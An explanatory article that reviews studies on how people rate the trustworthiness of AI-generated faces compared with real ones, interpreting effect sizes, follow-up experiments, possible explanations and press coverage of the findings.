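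In a 2022 conference abstract, *Synthetic Faces Are More Trustworthy Than Real Faces*, Nightingale and Farid report that the 223 participants read a short introduction about assessing trustworthiness and then rated each face from 1 (very untrustworthy) to 7 (very trustworthy). The synthetic faces averaged 4.82 and the real ones 4.48. Since 4 is the middle of the scale, participants on average found both kinds slightly trustworthy.

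A face's gender affected its trustworthiness rating more than whether it was real or synthetic. Women's faces averaged 4.94 and men's 4.36, a gap of 0.58, compared with 0.34 between synthetic and real faces. Participants also rated Black faces slightly more trustworthy than South Asian faces, but race otherwise had no effect. Neither gender nor race can explain why the synthetic faces scored higher, because the researchers had matched the real and synthetic sets on both.

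### What 7.7% means

The 7.7% is the 0.34-point gap as a share of the real faces' average rating. (The rounded averages give 7.6%.) It doesn't mean that 7.7% more people trusted the synthetic faces, or that anyone would have acted on that trust, for example by lending money. A participant who rated one in three synthetic faces one point higher would produce a gap of about this size.

The percentage also depends on how the researchers numbered the scale. If they had labelled the same seven steps from −3 to +3, the same answers would have averaged 0.82 for synthetic faces and 0.48 for real ones, making the synthetic average 71% higher. The gap in points, which is about 6% of the distance from the lowest rating to the highest, is easier to interpret.

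Nightingale and Farid also report an effect size, d, of 0.49, which is the gap divided by a standard deviation. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, presumably that of the participants' average scores, since single ratings on a seven-point scale usually vary more. If so, one person looking at one profile picture would find the difference harder to notice than 0.49 suggests.

The gap was small but consistent. Based on the published test statistic, the average gap was about as large as the standard deviation of the gap across participants. If the individual gaps followed a bell curve, about five in six participants gave the synthetic faces a higher average rating. The three highest-rated faces were synthetic and the four lowest-rated were real, according to the World Economic Forum's *People trust AI fake faces more than real ones* (2022), which takes the detail from New Scientist.

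### The same faces with new raters

Alexis McGuire, a doctoral student in psychology at Lancaster, led a follow-up study, *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy*, with Nightingale, Farid and two other researchers. The Journal of Vision published it in July 2026, according to ThePrint's *People trust AI faces more than real ones, says new study*.

McGuire's team added 400 faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, to the 400 real and 400 StyleGAN2 faces from 2022. When 169 participants judged whether faces were real or synthetic, they were right 58.4% of the time and found the Firefly faces less realistic than the StyleGAN2 ones. A new group then rated the faces' trustworthiness on the same seven-point scale. Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* gives the results.

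| Faces | Average rating, 2022 | Average rating, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 4.48 | 4.03 |
| StyleGAN2 | 4.82 | 4.36 |
| Adobe Firefly | not included | 4.70 |

The gap between real and StyleGAN2 faces was 0.33 of a point, almost exactly the same as four years earlier, so the result was not specific to the first group of raters. But both studies used the same pictures, and their research teams overlapped. To find out whether the result holds beyond this set, an independent laboratory would need to generate new StyleGAN2 faces and match them to real ones.

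Participants trusted the Firefly faces most, although they looked less real. McGuire suggests that different psychological mechanisms may drive judgements of realism and trustworthiness. Her result counts against the simpler idea that faces get better ratings by looking more real, though that idea fits some older evidence. In 2017, Balas and Pacella found that people trusted the artificial faces of the time less than real ones, and *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* suggests differences in realism as a reason why studies of computer-generated and AI-generated faces disagree about attractiveness. Realism may affect ratings less once faces no longer look plainly artificial.

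### Smiling, averageness and attractiveness

People tend to trust smiling faces more, and 65.5% of the real faces were smiling, compared with 58.8% of the synthetic ones. Smiling should therefore have favoured the real faces, so it is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap might have been slightly larger if the researchers had matched the two sets exactly on expression.

Nightingale and Farid suggest instead that people trust synthetic faces more because these faces tend to resemble an average face, and people tend to trust average faces. In TRT World's *We can't tell apart deepfakes from real people*, Nightingale said that such faces may feel familiar, and that this familiarity may produce the trust. Raters in a study by Miller and colleagues did find synthetic White faces more average than real ones, but the researchers didn't ask them about trustworthiness.

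Nightingale later tested the idea with Ivory in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, using the 1,200 faces and the ratings from McGuire's study. Software located 478 points on each face, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. After aligning the faces, the researchers averaged the positions of these points across the real faces in each of the eight combinations of gender and race. They then counted a face, real or synthetic, as more average the closer its points were to the average for its own combination.

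The StyleGAN2 faces were more average than the real ones, by about half a standard deviation, which supports the first half of the explanation. The second half, that people trust more average faces more, held for only some groups of faces. Ivory and Nightingale looked at 24 groups, one for each combination of source, gender and race. Trustworthiness ratings rose with averageness in ten of them, fell in one (real East Asian men) and showed no significant trend in the other 13. Accuracy at telling real from synthetic faces didn't change with averageness in any group.

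Their figures also give a rough estimate of how much averageness could contribute. Ratings rose by about 0.29 of a point for each standard deviation of averageness across the StyleGAN2 groups, and by about 0.07 across the real ones. Half a standard deviation would therefore add between 0.03 and 0.15 of a point, which is less than half of the 0.33-point gap. Averageness explains even less about Firefly, whose faces were about as average as StyleGAN2's but scored 0.34 of a point higher.

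The link with trust was most common among the StyleGAN2 faces, appearing in five of eight groups, against three for Firefly and two for real faces. Ivory and Nightingale offer a technical explanation that they call speculative. StyleGAN generators can use a "truncation trick" that pulls the random numbers towards their average before turning them into a face. This improves picture quality but reduces variety, and it may cluster the faces around a type that people happen to find trustworthy.

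The 478 points capture only the shape of a face. Raters could also see skin texture, hair and background, so a face might look typical in ways the points miss. Still, averageness of shape, the version of the explanation that could be measured directly, accounts for too little.

Attractiveness may better explain why people rated the synthetic faces more trustworthy. People tend to trust attractive faces more, and synthetic faces are often attractive. Miller's raters found the White StyleGAN2 faces attractive, and Tucciarelli, Vehar and colleagues (2022), in *On the realness of people who do not exist*, found the same with their own selection of GAN faces. Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, asked 550 American adults to rate faces from 23 newer text-to-image generators. Raters found the faces from every generator more attractive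 than photographs of real people, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on a seven-point scale, although the prompts never mentioned looks.

Alvero's team expected this partly because companies tune such generators towards pictures that users like. The same tuning might help explain Firefly's high trust ratings, but StyleGAN2 simply imitated photographs from Flickr. There is also some evidence against attractiveness as the explanation. Ivory and Nightingale cite research on real faces in which trust rose with typicality but had no similar relationship with attractiveness, though their own model did not include attractiveness. A straightforward test would be to collect attractiveness ratings for the 800 faces from 2022 and check how much of the trust gap remained among equally attractive ones.

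### Whether higher ratings lead to more trust

All these ratings come from people who saw real and synthetic faces mixed together, which may have affected the scores. In a simulated hiring task with 570 participants, Alvero and colleagues found that people who had seen very attractive AI-generated faces then rated real candidates as less trustworthy and less hireable, and advanced fewer of them to interview. Retouched photographs had no such effect. Some of the 2022 gap could therefore come from real faces looking worse beside synthetic ones. The real faces' average fell from 4.48 to 4.03 when McGuire's team added the Firefly faces. But the StyleGAN2 average fell just as much, and the second group of raters may simply have been less trusting.

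Robbins and Grigoryeva's survey, reported in *The effects of facial appearance on measures of generalized trust* (2024), avoided this problem by showing each person only one kind of face. It randomly assigned 5,001 American adults to one of five sets of six faces. Four sets contained photographs of real people, and the fifth came from This Person Does Not Exist. The survey also asked more concrete questions than a general rating does. Respondents said how far they would trust each stranger to keep a damaging secret, repay a $1,000 loan, look after a child or other loved one, or give advice about money.

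The synthetic set scored about the same as the photographs. Only one set scored noticeably lower, and the researchers had filled it with faces that earlier raters had found especially untrustworthy.

This is the best evidence that the 2022 gap may not carry over to more specific decisions, but the test has weaknesses. Six faces is a small sample, and the researchers had not matched the synthetic faces to the photographs. More importantly, a set of faces that earlier raters had found especially trustworthy also scored no higher than the rest, so the questions were apparently not sensitive to a favourable first impression. Such impressions may matter little when money or a child is at stake, or the survey may have been unable to detect a modest advantage for synthetic faces. Robbins and Grigoryeva call their result consistent with the 2022 study, which they say found the two kinds of face "comparably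 trustworthy", but this understates the difference Nightingale and Farid reported.

Tucciarelli and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour. Their participants saw a face for three seconds, then a dense cloud of letters and an estimate of how many letters it contained, supposedly made by the person shown. Participants gave their own estimate and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The closer they stayed to the suggested number, the more they were relying on that person.

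In the researchers' planned comparison, 54 participants relied equally on real and synthetic faces. An unplanned analysis found that they relied more on faces they had earlier judged to be real, whether or not they were right. But the researchers had told participants that real people tried hard to give a good estimate, while an algorithm picked the numbers for synthetic faces at random. Anyone who believed this had good reason to ignore estimates from faces that looked fake, so the finding is weak evidence about trust in faces.

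The next experiment compared 116 people who knew from the start that some faces were synthetic with 116 who did not. The informed group relied slightly less on the suggested estimates overall. If one person were picked at random from each group, the informed person would be the less reliant one about 59% of the time. People in the uninformed group were slightly more likely to copy an estimate exactly if other raters had found the face trustworthy, but the trustworthiness ratings made no difference in the informed group.

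A trustworthy-looking face can therefore influence what people do, at least in a low-stakes guessing task, but the influence may disappear once they suspect that some of the faces are fake. A study of Airbnb profiles by Jakesch and colleagues fits this pattern. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) report that readers in that study trusted profiles with an AI label less, but only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing.

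None of these experiments tested whether a synthetic profile picture makes a fraud or disinformation campaign more successful. Farid told Scientific American that synthetic faces "could be highly effective when used for nefarious purposes". That is a reasonable worry, but it goes beyond what the ratings measured.

### Headlines and reactions

Most news reports gave the numbers correctly but overstated them in the headline. Vice's headline, *People Trust Deepfake Faces More Than Real Faces*, is typical, as the article reports only that people rated the synthetic faces "slightly more trustworthy". The World Economic Forum also paired a headline about trust with an accurate account of the ratings. This mistake was easy to make because the researchers' own title calls the faces "more trustworthy" without mentioning ratings, and Lancaster's press office put the word "MORE" in capitals.

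Some articles got the figures wrong. Biometric Update's *Despite facial recognition misgivings, we seem ready to trust synthetic faces* reported that participants judged synthetic faces more trustworthy "7.7 percent of the time". Read literally, this would mean that participants judged real faces at least as trustworthy in more than nine comparisons out of ten, the reverse of the finding.

Some press reports also misdescribed the accuracy scores. TRT World wrote that people could "pick out the fakes with less than 50 percent accuracy", but the 48.2% covers real and synthetic faces together. The claim is still true, because participants recognised about 45% of the synthetic faces. The Decoder similarly presented the trained group's 59% as accuracy in detecting deepfakes. It also said that facial expressions were evenly distributed between the two sets, although the real faces smiled more often.

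Publicity and news coverage also exaggerated later studies. Royal Holloway's *People's trust of 'fake faces'* (2022), the press release for Tucciarelli's experiments, opens by claiming that participants tended to trust synthetic faces over real ones, but the planned comparison had not found this. In the same release, Manos Tsakiris, who led the laboratory, describes trust as "drastically reduced" once people learn about AI images, though the difference was small. In 2026, ThePrint reported that nobody had examined the trustworthiness of AI-generated faces before McGuire's study, but Lancaster University had claimed only that the study was the first to do so with diffusion models.

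The outside experts whom Scientific American interviewed in 2022 were more concerned with detection than with trust. Piotr Didyk, of the University of Italian Switzerland, thought the world had entered an era of "dangerous deepfakes" and expected tools for equally convincing video to follow soon. Wael Abd-Almageed, of the University of Southern California, saw detection as one more forensics problem and feared that scientists would conclude from such findings that it was hopeless. Sam Gregory, of the human rights organisation WITNESS, wanted researchers to work harder on detection tools, partly because people overestimate their own ability to spot fakes. None of the three is quoted questioning the trust result or asking how large it was.

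Nightingale and Farid want developers to build robust watermarks into image generators so that software can later identify the pictures. They consider easy access to the technology the greatest threat, so they ask researchers to reconsider publishing code that anyone can use without restriction. They also call for ethical guidelines on creating and distributing synthetic media, and they discourage developing technology "simply because it is possible" when its risks exceed its benefits. In their October 2022 summary, they add that large technology companies should pay more attention to how people misuse their services.

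The first two experiments provide most of the support for these measures. If people can't recognise synthetic faces even after a short lesson, they need some other safeguard, and they would need it even if raters had trusted both kinds of face equally. Some synthetic pictures would still lack watermarks, however, because anyone who already has a copy of a generator that doesn't add them can keep using it.

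Visible labels based on those watermarks could also mislead people about unlabeled images. Mitrevska and colleagues cite research which found that warnings on disputed content made readers more likely to believe items without a warning. If the same happened with faces, a synthetic portrait from a generator that doesn't watermark its images would look more credible than it does now.
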